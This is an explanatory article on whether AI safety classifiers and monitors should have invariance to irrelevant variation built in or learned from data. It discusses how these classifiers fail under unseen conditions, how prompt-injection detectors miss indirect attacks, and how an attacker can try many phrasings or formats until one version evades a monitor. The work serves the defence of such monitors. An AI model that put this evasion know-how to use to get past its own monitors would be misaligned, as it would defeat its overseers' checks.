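# Built-in versus learned invariance in safety classifiers under unseen conditions

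## Safety classifiers, irrelevant variation and the meaning of invariance

A safety classifier is a model that labels text, or the behaviour of an AI agent, as harmful or harmless. Companies that offer large language models run these classifiers alongside them because training a model to refuse harmful requests is not yet robust enough on its own (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026, *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*). A safety classifier that runs during deployment is also called a monitor. Its output can be used to block an answer or flag the exchange for further review.

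A safety classifier's verdict should depend only on whether the input is harmful. Length, phrasing, file format and the names of an agent's tools usually don't affect whether an input is harmful, but changing any of them changes the numbers the classifier uses to compute its verdict, so the verdict can change too. A classifier is invariant to such a change if its output stays the same.

Suppose a user sends a short message asking for a script that copies customer records out of a company's database without permission. The user can also paste this request into a long code file, where a single harmful sentence sits among hundreds of thousands of harmless tokens (the words or parts of words that a language model processes). Kramár and colleagues built test inputs of this sort by placing harmful requests before a set of code repositories, after them, or just before the last one. The user can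 also reword the request as a polite question or in legal prose. If the user instead gives the request to an agent that carries it out using file and database tools, the classifier receives an agent trace. In *BraveGuard* (Feng, Du and colleagues, 2026), a trace contains the user's request, the agent's messages, its tool calls and their outputs, file operations and the final response.

The right verdict is "harmful" in all four cases. In the last case, the trace would be harmless if the agent had refused, even though it would contain the same request. Feng and colleagues keep traces of refusals in their training data for contrast.

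### Guard models and activation probes

A guard model is a language model used as a safety classifier for text. The pattern goes back to *Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023). Its prompt contains a numbered list of harm categories, an instruction to judge either the user or the assistant, the conversation, and the required output format. The model answers "safe" or "unsafe", and after "unsafe" it lists the categories violated. The probability it assigns to the first word of its answer serves as a score. Current open guard models have between 1 and 9 billion parameters, according to *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPU-Deployable Safety Classification* (2026), and need a graphics processor to answer at a usable speed.

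An activation probe is a small classifier that reads the internal activations of the monitored model. For every token, a language model computes a long list of numbers at each of its layers, and these lists are its activations. The simplest probe in Kramár and colleagues' comparison takes the activations h₁ to hₙ at one middle layer, multiplies each by a learned list of weights w, and averages the results over the n tokens:

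s(x) = (w·h₁ + w·h₂ + … + w·hₙ) / n

A logistic function then turns s into a number between 0 and 1. The averaging step is an example of pooling, which combines many scores or features into one by a fixed or weighted rule. Taking the maximum is another example. Because the monitored model computes its activations anyway, the probe adds very little computation. Kramár and colleagues estimate that their probes cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run as a classifier that is a full language model.

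Probes can also classify agent traces. In *Agent Safety From Within*, Jiao and Anderson (2026) convert a finished trace into one long text and run it through a frozen language model. They pool the activations into a single vector by averaging them or keeping only those of the last token. A logistic regression then maps that vector to a probability that the trace is unsafe. The language model only reads the trace and need not be the one that acted as the agent.

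The two forms can also be combined. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues at Anthropic, 2026) describes a system in which a linear probe screens every exchange and passes the suspicious ones to a second stage, which combines a probe with a separate language-model classifier.

### Error rates and the threshold

The classifier flags an input x if its score s(x) exceeds a threshold τ. The false positive rate is the share of harmless inputs that it flags, and the false negative rate is the share of harmful inputs that it misses. Raising τ lowers the false positive rate and raises the false negative rate.

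One way to choose τ is to set a limit on the false alarm rate. Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AUROC*, score a sample of harmless inputs and place τ so that a share α of the scores, 5% or 1%, lies above it. Kramár and colleagues instead minimise a weighted average of errors on validation data. A false alarm on ordinary traffic gets a weight of 50, a missed attack 5, and a false alarm on an innocent security question that resembles an attack 2. The heavy weight on ordinary traffic makes sense given its volume. In a million harmless exchanges, a false positive rate of 5% means 50,000 false alarms. Cunningham and colleagues report that their system flags 0.05% of production traffic, which would be 500 in a million.

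Both methods set the threshold using scores from one sample. Under other conditions, the same classifier will produce more false positives if harmless inputs score a little higher, and more false negatives if harmful inputs score lower.

Tehabsim and colleagues set thresholds for a 5% false positive rate on 200 prompts from Dolly, a curated collection of instructions, and then applied them to harmless messages from real users in two other collections, ToxicChat and WildChat. A linear probe flagged 12 to 20% of the ToxicChat messages and 15 to 26% of the WildChat messages, depending on which of four language models it read. With so small a sample, chance could explain a rate of up to about 9%, but not most of these rates. Part of the gap probably comes from the probe's training, since its harmless examples included other Dolly prompts and Dolly prompts scored low. When they set the threshold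 on ToxicChat instead, the probe's average detection rate over twelve families of attack fell from 95% to 71% on one model (Llama-2) and from 77% to 40% on another (Vicuna).

Similar failures occur with agents. *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026) describes a guardrail based on text similarity, whose threshold produced no false alarms on 192 calibration cases for either of two models. On new request templates and source formats, the guardrail raised 15 false alarms in 192 cases for one model and 69 in 192 for the other. Templates and formats changed together, so the experiment does not separate their effects.

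Miss rates can rise just as sharply. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) examines detectors of prompt injection, an attack that plants instructions in text for an AI system to follow. With thresholds fixed at a 1% false positive rate on direct attacks, the detectors missed 69 to 97% of one kind of indirect attack. Resetting the threshold does not always help. One detector scored harmless documents from the indirect sources so high that it still missed over 98% of the attacks when its threshold was reset to keep false positives at 1%.

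That last case is a failure of ranking, because no threshold can separate the scores of harmful and harmless inputs. In other cases the ranking is sound and only the threshold is wrong. Researchers measure ranking with the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen harmful input scores above a randomly chosen harmless one (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect). Tehabsim and colleagues found a detector with an AUROC of 0.94 on one family of attacks that caught only 11% of them at a false positive rate of 5.4%. At a false positive rate of 7.6%, it caught all of them. A high AUROC under new conditions is therefore weak evidence that a deployed classifier will keep working there, and comparisons that report only AUROC don't settle whether it will.

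### Nuisance variables, orbits and invariance

A nuisance variable is a property of the input that varies but should not change the label. Let c be the content that decides whether an input is harmful, z some other property such as length, and y the correct label. The definitions of invariance and equivariance below follow *In What Ways Are Deep Neural Networks Invariant* (Kvinge, Emerson and colleagues, 2022), which states them for image models.

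| Term | Formula | In the running example |
|---|---|---|
| Nuisance variable z | y(c, z) = y(c, z′) for all z, z′ | The number of lines of ordinary code around the request |
| Transformation g | g·x(c, z) = x(c, z′) | Adding 500 lines of code in front of the request |
| Orbit of x | Gx = {gx : g in G} | The request in every possible amount of surrounding code |
| Invariance of f | f(gx) = f(x) for every g in G | The verdict is "harmful" with or without the extra code |
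| Equivariance of f | f(gx) = g f(x) for every g in G | A marker on the harmful sentence moves down by 500 lines |

G is the set of transformations under consideration, and f can be the whole classifier or part of it. In the last row, g on the right-hand side acts on the output, so the output must change in step with the input. Invariance is the special case in which g leaves the output unchanged. Kvinge and colleagues give the example of a picture of a dog. Its mirror image still shows a dog, but the box that an object detector draws around the dog has to move with it.

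The definitions require G to be a group, which means that transformations can be combined and each can be undone. Rotations of an image satisfy this. Changes of background have no known group structure, as Kvinge and colleagues acknowledge, and rewording is at least as hard to formalize, because nobody can list every paraphrase of a sentence. In practice, researchers test a sample of the orbit. *Guarding the Meaning* (Pinneri and Louizos, 2025) uses a language model to paraphrase an assistant's answer, discards the paraphrases that the model judges to have changed the meaning, and tests whether a guard model gives the rest the same label as the original. The paper cites a case in which "I am sorry, I cannot answer that" received a safety score of 0.98, but an equally harmless refusal in other words received 0.41, which is on the unsafe side of the 0.5 threshold.

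Pinneri and Louizos's condition concerns the label. Invariance of the score is stricter, since a score can drift from 0.98 to 0.60 without crossing a decision threshold of 0.5. It also has a practical advantage, because a classifier whose scores are constant across an orbit gives the whole orbit the same verdict at any threshold.

Whether a property is a nuisance depends on the labelling rule, and Llama Guard's training data include examples of both cases. Inan and colleagues shuffled the numbers of the harm categories in the prompt and kept the verdicts the same, updating only the category numbers listed in them. In some prompts, they also deleted every category that the conversation violated and changed the label to "safe". Both are edits to the same list, but only the deletion should change a good guard model's judgement of whether the conversation is safe.

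A classifier can be invariant without being accurate. One that labels everything "harmless" always satisfies f(gx) = f(x). Kvinge and colleagues found a similar problem when they compared image networks on rotated pictures. The final outputs of untrained networks with random weights changed less than those of trained ones, probably because an untrained network's output barely depends on its input. Measurements of invariance should therefore be reported with the classifier's false positive and false negative rates.

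### Seen conditions, new combinations and unseen conditions

A classifier can pass one test of invariance and fail another, depending on how the test conditions relate to the training data. Suppose the training data contain harmful requests written as short messages, in both plain and formal wording. The data also contain harmful requests inside code files of up to 1,000 lines, but only in plain wording.

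- **Seen conditions.** The test uses a new harmful request in a short, formal message. Training covered that length and that wording together.
- **New combinations of seen conditions.** The test puts a formally worded request inside a 1,000-line file. Training covered the wording and the length, but never both at once.
- **Unseen conditions.** The test uses a 100,000-line file, or a trace from an agent with tools that appear nowhere in the training data. Researchers call such inputs out-of-distribution (OOD).

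A safety classifier can perform much worse on kinds of data that were absent from its training. Jiao and Anderson trained a linear probe on traces from six benchmarks and tested it on other traces from the same six. Its mean macro-F1, which averages F1 over the safe and unsafe classes and has a maximum of 100, was 80.7. When they instead trained on five benchmarks and tested on the sixth, rotating through all six, the mean dropped to 62.6. The strongest guard model in the comparison, which they did not retrain, scored 62.3 in the first test and 61.1 in the second, so little of the drop comes from the test traces being harder. A change in input length can have a similar effect. One of Kramár and colleagues' probes, trained only on short inputs, missed 10% of short attacks and 88% of long ones.

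Guard models have the same trouble when they move from chat to agents. Most were trained on single prompts or short dialogues, as *AgentDoG* (2026) observes, so a long trace full of tool calls is an unseen condition for them. Feng and colleagues found that Llama Guard 3 caught under 4% of the unsafe traces from an agent running on GPT-5.5, while a Llama Guard model that they trained on traces caught 93%. However, their training and test traces came from the same agent program, OpenClaw, so the test covered new tasks in a familiar format. Their published accuracy and recall figures also imply that the false positive rate rose from about 6% to about 47%.

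Test data can also be unseen to different degrees. In *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?*, Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues (2026) built a simple probe from eleven datasets of regulatory and safety cases. When they left one dataset out, the probe's average AUROC on that dataset was 0.73, compared with 0.85 for probes built from the dataset under test. When they left out all the safety datasets, or all the regulatory ones, AUROC on the omitted family fell to about chance. Results on "unseen data" are therefore hard to interpret without knowing what related data stayed in training.

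Invariance can be built in or learned. Building it in means choosing an architecture or computation for which f(gx) = f(x) holds whatever the trained weights are. The usual method is pooling, such as taking the maximum of a list of scores, which does not depend on their order.

A classifier can learn invariance by training on varied versions of the same inputs. Augmentation adds transformed copies with their labels unchanged, while consistency training penalises the classifier for giving different outputs for different versions of an input. Neither method guarantees invariance to a transformation that was missing from training. The dispute between built-in and learned invariance is about unseen conditions, where a designer may not know in advance which transformations will occur.

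## The case for building invariance into the architecture

A developer can test a classifier only on conditions that somebody thought of. Cross-validation, the standard way of checking a model on held-out data, cannot show how the model performs under a shift that the developer did not foresee and include in the evaluation set (Lyle, 2022, *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics*). Researchers who favour built-in invariance want a property that holds without such foresight. If a classifier's computation ignores the order of an agent's tool list, reordering the list never changes the verdict, even on inputs unlike anything in the training data.

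### Averaging over a group of transformations

The most general method takes an existing classifier f and averages its scores over every version of the input. Suppose a guard model reads an agent trace that begins with descriptions of three tools. The descriptions can stand in six orders, and the order should not affect the verdict. Let G be the group of these six reorderings and |G| its size. The averaged classifier f° is

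f°(x) = (1/|G|) · Σ f(gx), summed over all g in G

Lyle, van der Wilk and colleagues (2020), in *On the Benefits of Invariance in Neural Networks*, call this feature averaging. To see that f° is exactly invariant, replace x by hx, where h is any reordering in G:

f°(hx) = (1/|G|) · Σ f(ghx), summed over all g in G

Here gh means "apply h, then g". G is closed, meaning that applying two of its members in turn always gives another member, so every gh is one of the six reorderings. Since h has an inverse, different choices of g give different gh. As g runs through the six reorderings, gh therefore runs through all six too, possibly in a different order. The sums for f°(hx) and f°(x) contain the same six terms, so f°(hx) = f°(x). This proof holds whatever the weights of f or its training data.

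Without closure, the proof fails and averaging no longer guarantees invariance. Suppose the set contains only two transformations, "leave the input alone" and "add 500 lines of code in front", and a classifier gives a harmful request a score of 0.9 on its own, 0.7 behind 500 lines and 0.3 behind 1,000 lines. The averaged score is (0.9 + 0.7)/2 = 0.8 for the bare request and (0.7 + 0.3)/2 = 0.5 for the request behind 500 lines. The two differ because the second average includes the score at 1,000 lines, and the set has no transformation that adds 1,000 lines to the bare request. A closed set would have to include adding every multiple of 500 lines, so it would be infinite and a finite average could not cover it.

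The same argument works for the maximum. Replacing x by hx only reorders the list of scores f(gx), which leaves the largest score unchanged. The minimum, the median and a majority vote also give exactly invariant classifiers.

Averaging over a larger group takes more runs of the classifier. Three tools have six possible orders and so require six runs, but ten tools require 3,628,800. A designer can average over a random sample of the orders instead, but the invariance is then only approximate. When Lyle and colleagues trained image networks by averaging each prediction over a few random rotations, the loss of the averaged prediction fell during training while the loss of a single run rose. A developer who later dropped the averaging to save money would be left with a classifier that had become worse during training.

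### Weight sharing and pooling

Another construction takes less computation because it runs the network only once per input. It applies the same weights to every part of the input, so that transforming the input only rearranges the resulting features, and then pools the features with an operation whose result does not depend on their arrangement. Convolutional networks for images are the best-known example. They slide the same filter over all positions, so when an object moves left, the filter's responses move left with it, and the maximum over positions stays the same, apart from effects at the image border.

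Let φ be the part with shared weights, which is equivariant, and p the pooling step, which is invariant. Then

p(φ(gx)) = p(gφ(x)) = p(φ(x))

The whole classifier is invariant, again for any weights. Both equalities have to hold exactly, for every g under consideration.

Zaheer, Kottur and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Sets*, worked this out for inputs that are unordered sets. Their network computes

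f(X) = ρ(φ(x₁) + φ(x₂) + … + φ(xₘ))

where φ turns each element into a list of numbers and ρ turns the sum into an output. Applied to an agent trace, φ would score each tool call separately and ρ would decide from the total. Reordering the calls cannot change the verdict, because addition ignores order. *Advances in Set Function Learning* (2025), a survey, treats this design as the pioneering one in its field.

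Zaheer and colleagues prove that the restricted form above can express every function of a set that ignores order, given a suitable φ and ρ, as long as the elements come from a countable collection. For finite sets, we can number all possible elements 1, 2, 3 and so on, and let φ give element number n the value 2ⁿ. The sum then identifies the set, just as the digits of a binary number show which powers of two it contains, and ρ can map that sum to the right answer. Texts are countable, so the theorem covers sets of messages or tool calls. For elements described by real numbers, such as activations, Zaheer and colleagues could prove it only for sets of a fixed size. The theorem also does not establish whether training will find a suitable φ and ρ.

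The elements can also influence each other before the pooling step. Zaheer and colleagues show that a standard layer with M inputs and M outputs is equivariant to reordering only if its weight matrix has one value λ along the diagonal, plus a second value γ added to every entry. Each output then depends on its own input and on the sum of all inputs. For ten tool calls, such a layer has two free weights instead of the 100 in an unrestricted layer.

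In one of their experiments, networks trained to add up sets of at most 10 digits were tested on sets of up to 100. The set network stayed far more accurate on the longer sets than two recurrent networks, which read the digits one after another. A version with handwritten digits shows the limits of this advantage. The best classifiers misread about 1% of single digits, so the chance of misreading at least one of 50 is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 40%, and the set network's measured error was close to that. Pooling made the result independent of order, but the errors of φ still accumulated as the sets grew.

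Restricting the form of the classifier also reduces the number of rules that training must choose among. Lyle and colleagues count the rules that give a yes-or-no answer based on a list of k yes-or-no features. There are 2 to the power 2ᵏ such rules, or 2¹⁰²⁴ when k = 10. A rule that ignores the order of the features can depend only on how many of them are "yes", so 2¹¹ = 2,048 rules remain.

Built-in invariance had a large effect in an experiment on classifying household objects from laser scans, where each scan is a list of points in no meaningful order. A network with max pooling over the points had a training error of 24% and a test error of 24.5%. Replacing the pooling with an ordinary fully connected layer reduced the training error to 0.2% but raised the test error to 65%. The second network had many more weights, so the loss of invariance may not explain the whole difference. An intermediate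 network, which ignored order only within each of eight groups of points, had a test error of 24.8%, almost as good as the fully invariant network.

### What averaging does to the loss

A consistent classifier can be consistently wrong, so supporters of built-in invariance also need an argument about accuracy. Lyle and colleagues supply one for convex loss functions. A loss ℓ is convex if the loss of an average prediction is never higher than the average loss of the predictions. Squared error and log loss, the usual choice for training classifiers, both qualify. Jensen's inequality then gives, for every input x with label y,

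ℓ(f°(x), y) ≤ (1/|G|) · Σ ℓ(f(gx), y)

The right-hand side is the average loss over the orbit, which is what training with augmentation minimizes. Suppose a classifier scores two versions of a harmful request at 0.9 and 0.3. The log loss, −ln(score), is 0.11 for the first and 1.20 for the second, which averages 0.65. Averaging the scores first gives 0.6, which has a lower loss of 0.51.

The inequality compares a network with its own average and does not show which of two separately trained networks is better. Lyle and colleagues conclude from it that even a developer who trained with augmentation should average over the transformations at deployment.

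Averaging over the orbit can raise the error when some versions of an input are more common than others, because the average loss over the orbit then no longer matches the average loss on real traffic. *To Augment or Not to Augment?* (2025) reviews Elesedy and Zaidi's theorem that averaging at test time always improves generalization when the data distribution is itself invariant. The paper then constructs a non-invariant distribution for which averaging raises the error without limit. Chatbot users do not send short and long versions of a request equally often, so the theorem's condition will rarely hold for a safety classifier.

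Averaging can also raise the error rate, because counting mistakes is not a convex loss. Suppose a harmful request has 20 versions and the threshold for flagging it is 0.5. The classifier gives 18 versions a score of 0.52 and the other two a score of 0.05, so it misses two. Averaging gives all 20 a score of 0.473, so the classifier misses every one, even though the mean log loss falls from 0.89 to 0.75. Lyle and colleagues give a counterexample of this kind, but in their image experiments averaging lowered the loss throughout and left accuracy roughly unchanged.

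### An attacker who chooses the conditions

The counterexample matters less when someone is trying to get past the classifier, because an attacker would have found and used one of the two versions that score 0.05. More generally, an average can fall below the threshold only if at least one of the scores does, so an averaged classifier misses a request only if the original classifier already missed some version of it. Averaging at a fixed threshold therefore never raises the miss rate against an attacker who can search the whole orbit.

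An attacker who can choose the conditions can try the same harmful request in many of them. If a classifier misses 5% of such requests in each of 20 conditions, and the misses are independent, it catches all 20 versions of a request with probability 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. For the other 64% of requests, at least one version gets through. A classifier with the same miss rate that is exactly invariant across the 20 conditions misses the same 5% of requests in all of them, so the attacker gains nothing by trying more than one condition.

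| Conditions the attacker can try | At least one miss, if misses are independent | Exactly invariant classifier |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 5 | 23% | 5% |
| 20 | 64% | 5% |
| 100 | 99% | 5% |

Independence is a pessimistic assumption. Some requests are hard to recognize in any wording, and a classifier will tend to miss every version of them. If half of the 5% error rate comes from requests the classifier misses in every condition, and the other misses are independent, the attacker's success rate over 20 conditions is 42%. If all misses coincide, the rate is 5% and the classifier already behaves like an invariant one. A developer can estimate how much a real classifier's misses coincide by testing the same requests in many conditions, but not from the average error rate in each condition.

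The 5% in the last column is an assumption about the invariant classifier. A developer who averages the original classifier's scores over the 20 conditions gets a miss rate between 0 and 64%, depending on how far below the threshold the missed versions score. Taking the maximum score instead reduces misses, because a harmful request then gets through only if all 20 versions do, but it also causes more false alarms. If each version of a harmless input has an independent 1% chance of being flagged, taking the maximum over 20 versions flags the input 18% of the time (1 − 0.99²⁰). The developer would then have to raise the threshold and lose part of the reduction in misses.

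The calculation also holds only if the 20 conditions form an orbit, because the classifier must reconstruct all 20 versions from whichever one the attacker sends before it can average over them. It can do this when the versions differ only in the order of a tool list, but generally not when they differ in wording. A program that paraphrases version 7 of a request will produce a different set of paraphrases than it would from version 1, so the averaged score depends on which version was sent and the guarantee no longer holds.

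### When training supplies the same symmetry

Augmentation trains an ordinary network on the same transformations, which usually makes it close to invariant on inputs like those in training. Supporters of built-in invariance object that this invariance may not carry over to other inputs. Lyle and colleagues tested this with two collections of small black-and-white pictures, handwritten digits (MNIST) and clothing (FashionMNIST). They trained fully connected networks on one collection, with every picture rotated by multiples of 90 degrees, and measured how much the output varied over the four rotations of a test picture.

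The networks' outputs varied little when new pictures from the collection used in training were rotated. As the networks trained on digits were trained for longer, their outputs became steadier for rotated digits but less steady for rotated clothes. Results on the unfamiliar collection also differed much more between training runs. An output averaged over the four rotations does not vary with rotation on either collection, by construction.

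These networks had seen all four rotations in training, and only the content of the pictures was new. An equivalent safety classifier would learn to ignore formal wording in requests about weapons but still react to it in requests about fraud. However, the experiment used small networks and simple pictures, and later measurements on image networks are less discouraging. Kvinge and colleagues found that learned invariance carried over mildly to unfamiliar images, and *The Lie Derivative for Measuring Learned Equivariance* (2022) reports that model scale and training methods improved equivariance more than one well-known architectural change did.

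Lyle and colleagues also identify a case in which augmentation produces exact invariance. If the model is linear, the loss is strictly convex, and the transformations act on the input as linear maps, then the weights that minimize the augmented loss are invariant. A linear activation probe meets the first condition but may not meet the third, because its inputs are activations, and a change to the text may not act on them as a linear map.

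Comparisons between built-in and learned invariance are unfair when only one of the networks averages over transformed inputs at prediction time. *Measuring the Symmetry--Data Exchange Rate* (2026) compares an equivariant network with an ordinary one trained on rotated inputs. With three or more rotations in the group, the augmented network never reached the target that the equivariant network reached. But the equivariant network in effect averages over all the rotations for each prediction, while the augmented one processes only one version of the input. When the augmented network also averaged at test time, it matched the equivariant one, because both were then performing the same computation. The advantage therefore came from averaging at prediction time, which a developer can add to a finished classifier without redesigning its layers.

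### Compute and scale

Even if built-in invariance helps small networks, large ones with enough data might learn the symmetry and perform just as well. *Exact equivariance, kept through training, buys zero-shot generalisation across the symmetry group* (2026) presents this as the strongest objection to its own case for equivariance. The objection is that an ordinary network trained on a wide enough range of rotations gains the same knowledge, so the special architecture might add nothing.

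Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues (2024), in *Does equivariance matter at scale?*, put the question to a test in physics. They trained two kinds of transformer, the architecture behind current language models, to predict how rigid objects move and collide in a simulation. One kind was an ordinary transformer. The other was equivariant to rotations, translations and reflections of space. Training budgets ran from 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁹ arithmetic operations, and each result below is the best loss L for a budget C, from curves fitted to all the runs:

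L = 1.03 / C^0.268 (ordinary)

L = 0.14 / C^0.236 (equivariant)

The equivariant transformer had about half the loss of the ordinary one across the whole range of compute. The two exponents agree within their margins of error, so there is no sign that more compute closes the gap. By the first formula, the ordinary transformer would need about 13 times as much compute to halve its loss.

Much of that advantage could disappear on real hardware. The budgets count idealized operations, and Brehmer and colleagues report that two models with the same count could differ in training time by up to a factor of ten. Their equivariant transformer consisted of many small operations that used the processors inefficiently.

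Another experiment varied the amount of training data at a fixed budget. With little data, the equivariant transformer performed far better than an ordinary one trained without augmentation. Augmentation closed this gap when training made thousands of passes over the data, but with a single pass it made no difference and the equivariant transformer kept its lead. All of these results concern efficiency on scenes from the same simulated dataset, so they don't show how either transformer would behave under unseen conditions.

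Ngo and Ravanbakhsh (2025), in *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields*, reach a stronger conclusion. They trained networks on 34 million examples to predict the energy of molecules and the forces on their atoms. Loss fell faster with compute in networks that had more of the physical symmetry built in, so their advantage grew as training compute increased. This was also true when compute was measured in hours of processor time, which answers the main doubt about the earlier comparison. The networks also differed in other ways, such as how many atoms could interact in one step, and these differences may explain part of the effect. But loss also fell faster when a single architecture represented rotations in more detail.

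The same experiments also tested two less demanding substitutes for an equivariant architecture. Adding a penalty to the training loss for violating the symmetry did not seem to give the same benefit. Averaging an ordinary network's predictions over several rotations at test time lowered its loss by a constant factor but did not change how fast the loss fell with compute, and the benefit levelled off after a few rotations.

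Both comparisons come from physics, where the symmetry is exact and known in advance and researchers train their networks from scratch. A guard model starts from a language model that someone else has already trained, and using equivariant layers throughout would mean giving up most of that training or repeating it. The realistic options for safety classifiers are averaging over versions of the input and pooling on top of existing features. Averaging over 20 versions multiplies the compute needed to run a guard model by 20. The relative increase is far greater for an activation probe, because each additional version needs its own run of a large language model.

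### Features that change beneath the pooling

Pooling on top of existing features adds almost no computation, but its guarantee is much weaker than it looks. Kvinge and colleagues split a network f into a first part f₁, which extracts features, and a second part f₂, which classifies them. They prove that if f₁ is exactly invariant, so is f, regardless of f₂. If f₁ is only approximately invariant, the proof no longer applies, and f₂ may amplify the remaining differences.

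For an activation probe, f₁ includes the language model. Averaging the probe's scores over all tokens gives the same result in any order, but only if the activations are reordered after the model has computed them. The model computes each token's activations from that token and the text before it, so 500 lines of code in front of a harmful request can change the activations of the request itself. In the notation used above, φ(gx) is then no longer a rearrangement of φ(x), and the invariance of p does not guarantee the same verdict. Shuffling the sentences of a message also falls outside the guarantee, even though it only changes their order.

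Supporters of built-in invariance can reply that this objection applies only to pooling in the wrong place. Feature averaging, as Lyle and colleagues define it, runs the entire classifier on each transformed version of the input, so its guarantee holds however the activations change in between. Alternatively, the designer can make φ equivariant by running the language model separately on each part of the input, such as each file or tool call, and then pool the results. No part can then affect another's features, and the verdict is exactly independent of the parts' order. However, the classifier would no longer detect harm that appears only when two parts are read together.

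The implementation can also make a built-in symmetry inexact. Kvinge and colleagues measured a network with layers designed to be equivariant to rotations by 45 degrees, and found that its equivariance decayed from layer to layer. They suspect that the errors come from fitting a rotated picture back onto a square grid of pixels. Reordering a list of tools requires no such approximation, so text is easier than images in this respect.

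Neither reply helps with transformations outside G. A classifier that averages over all orders of the tool list may still respond differently when a tool is renamed, and adding a transformation to G that affects harmfulness would make the classifier worse. Supporters answer that learned invariance offers no guarantee for new names either, or even for the order of the list. A designer can build in the few symmetries that are exact and practical and leave the others to training, which limits an attacker to the conditions that the guarantee does not cover.

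Kvinge and colleagues also prove that a network can be invariant even if neither of its parts is. For example, the rule (a + b)/2 averages two numbers and so ignores their order. One can compute it by first doubling a and then applying (a + 2b)/4 to the new pair, and each of these steps treats the two numbers differently. So if the features of a language model change with the tool order, the verdict does not necessarily change. To find out whether it does, the developer has to test the complete classifier on transformed inputs.

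## The case for learning invariance from data

Built-in invariance needs a rule that produces every version of an input. Nobody can write such a rule for rewording a request, moving it into another kind of document, or carrying out the same theft with another agent's tools. But examples of these changes are easy to collect. A language model can produce hundreds of paraphrases of a request, and a developer can run one task through several agent programs and save the traces. Supporters of learned invariance therefore conclude that a classifier has to learn from its training data to ignore most irrelevant variation in language.

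Proponents of learned invariance also argue that exact invariance can erase differences that matter. Bouyahia, LeBlanc and Marchand (2026), in *The Geometry of Invariant Learning*, give the example of handwritten digits, where a large enough rotation turns a 6 into a 9. Limiting the invariance to small rotations doesn't solve the problem. A classifier that gives every picture the same label before and after a 30-degree turn must also give it the same label after six such turns, which make a 6 into a 9. Paraphrasing has the same problem, because each step in a chain of paraphrases may look harmless to a reader while the last request differs greatly from the first. A trained classifier can keep its verdict under most small changes and still change it where the correct label changes. For example, it can learn that renaming a tool from "read_file" to "open_document" is irrelevant and that replacing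 "read_file" with "delete_file" may not be.

### Augmentation

With m labelled examples and n sampled transformations g₁ to gₙ, training with augmentation minimizes the average loss over all the transformed copies:

(1/mn) · Σᵢ Σⱼ ℓ(f(gⱼxᵢ), yᵢ)

For a guard model, a developer might take 10,000 labelled requests, have a language model reword each one five times, discard the rewordings that changed the meaning, and train on the originals and the remaining rewordings. Harmless and harmful requests need to be reworded in the same ways, because if only harmful requests appear in legal prose, the classifier can reduce its loss by treating legal prose as a sign of harm. Researchers have since used this approach to train guard models on paraphrases and to train activation probes on long inputs.

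Learning invariance from data leaves the architecture unchanged, so a developer can start from any pretrained model and run it once per input after training. However, the loss rewards a correct score on each version separately and does little to encourage agreement between versions. Suppose a classifier scores a harmful request at 0.9 in plain wording and 0.6 in formal wording, for an average log loss of 0.31. A classifier that scores both versions at 0.75 has a loss of 0.29, which is only slightly lower, even though its score doesn't change with the wording.

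### Consistency training

Consistency training adds a term for the disagreement between versions:

loss = task error + λ · disagreement = ℓ(f(x), y) + λ · D(f(x), f(gx))

D measures how far apart two outputs are, for example by the squared difference between the scores, and λ sets the weight of this penalty. In the example above, with λ = 5, the unsteady classifier has a task error of 0.11 on the plain version and a penalty of 5 × 0.3² = 0.45, for a total of 0.56. The steady one has a task error of 0.29 and no penalty, so training now favours it.

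The penalty doesn't use the label y, so a developer can also apply it to unlabelled traffic, which is far more plentiful than labelled examples. But it only makes the verdicts agree, so if the verdict on the original is wrong, the penalty pushes the verdicts on the other versions towards the same mistake. If λ is too large, the lowest-loss solution is a classifier that gives every input the same score.

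*Invariance-inducing regularization using worst-case transformations suffices to boost accuracy and spatial robustness* (Yang, Wang and Heinze-Deml, 2019) is an early comparison of learned and built-in invariance in image classification. It covers networks trained on photographs of objects (CIFAR-10) and house numbers (SVHN). Each test image was rotated by up to 30 degrees and shifted by up to 3 pixels in 775 different ways, and counted as correct only if the network labelled every version correctly. This corresponds to an attacker who can try all 775 conditions. The equivariant network in the table has layers designed for 90-degree rotations, shifts and reflections.

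| Network and training | CIFAR-10, unmodified | CIFAR-10, worst case | SVHN, unmodified | SVHN, worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, standard training | 92.1% | 9.5% | 95.5% | 18.9% |
| Ordinary, random rotations and shifts added | 89.9% | 58.3% | 94.0% | 82.6% |
| Ordinary, penalty on one random version | 89.3% | 73.5% | 96.2% | 90.7% |
| Ordinary, penalty and training on the worst of ten versions | 90.4% | 77.5% | 96.1% | 92.7% |
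| Equivariant, standard training | 93.4% | 16.9% | 96.1% | 25.1% |
| Equivariant, random rotations added | 93.1% | 71.6% | 95.1% | 84.9% |

Plain augmentation scored 13 points lower than the equivariant network in the worst case on CIFAR-10. With the consistency penalty, augmentation scored higher than the equivariant network in the worst case on both datasets. The equivariant network still scored 3 to 4 points higher on unmodified CIFAR-10 photographs.

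The comparison has weaknesses as evidence against built-in invariance. A network designed for quarter turns isn't guaranteed to be invariant to a turn of 17 degrees, so the test mostly used transformations outside the network's symmetry group. This mismatch doesn't fully explain the result, because Yang and colleagues also tested an architecture designed for continuous transformations, and its worst-case accuracy on house numbers was only 84.2% after training with rotations. They did not try the penalty on any of the equivariant networks, which it might also have improved. They also chose λ by worst-case accuracy on the test images, which favours the penalized networks, although they found that a wide range of values beat training without the penalty.

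The same paper proves that, with unlimited data, a classifier that minimizes the worst-case loss loses no ordinary accuracy, provided the label is the same across all versions of each input. The results on house-number images fit this theorem, since the penalty raised accuracy on unmodified images from 94.0% to 96.2%. On the object photographs, accuracy on unmodified images stayed below that of standard training, so the theorem offers little assurance for a finite training set.

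Later work has not settled the matter. The equivariant transformer performed better in physics simulations by Brehmer and colleagues. But Bouyahia and colleagues cite recent systems for predicting protein folding and molecular shapes whose developers found built-in invariance unnecessary and used augmentation instead.

### Exposure to varied data

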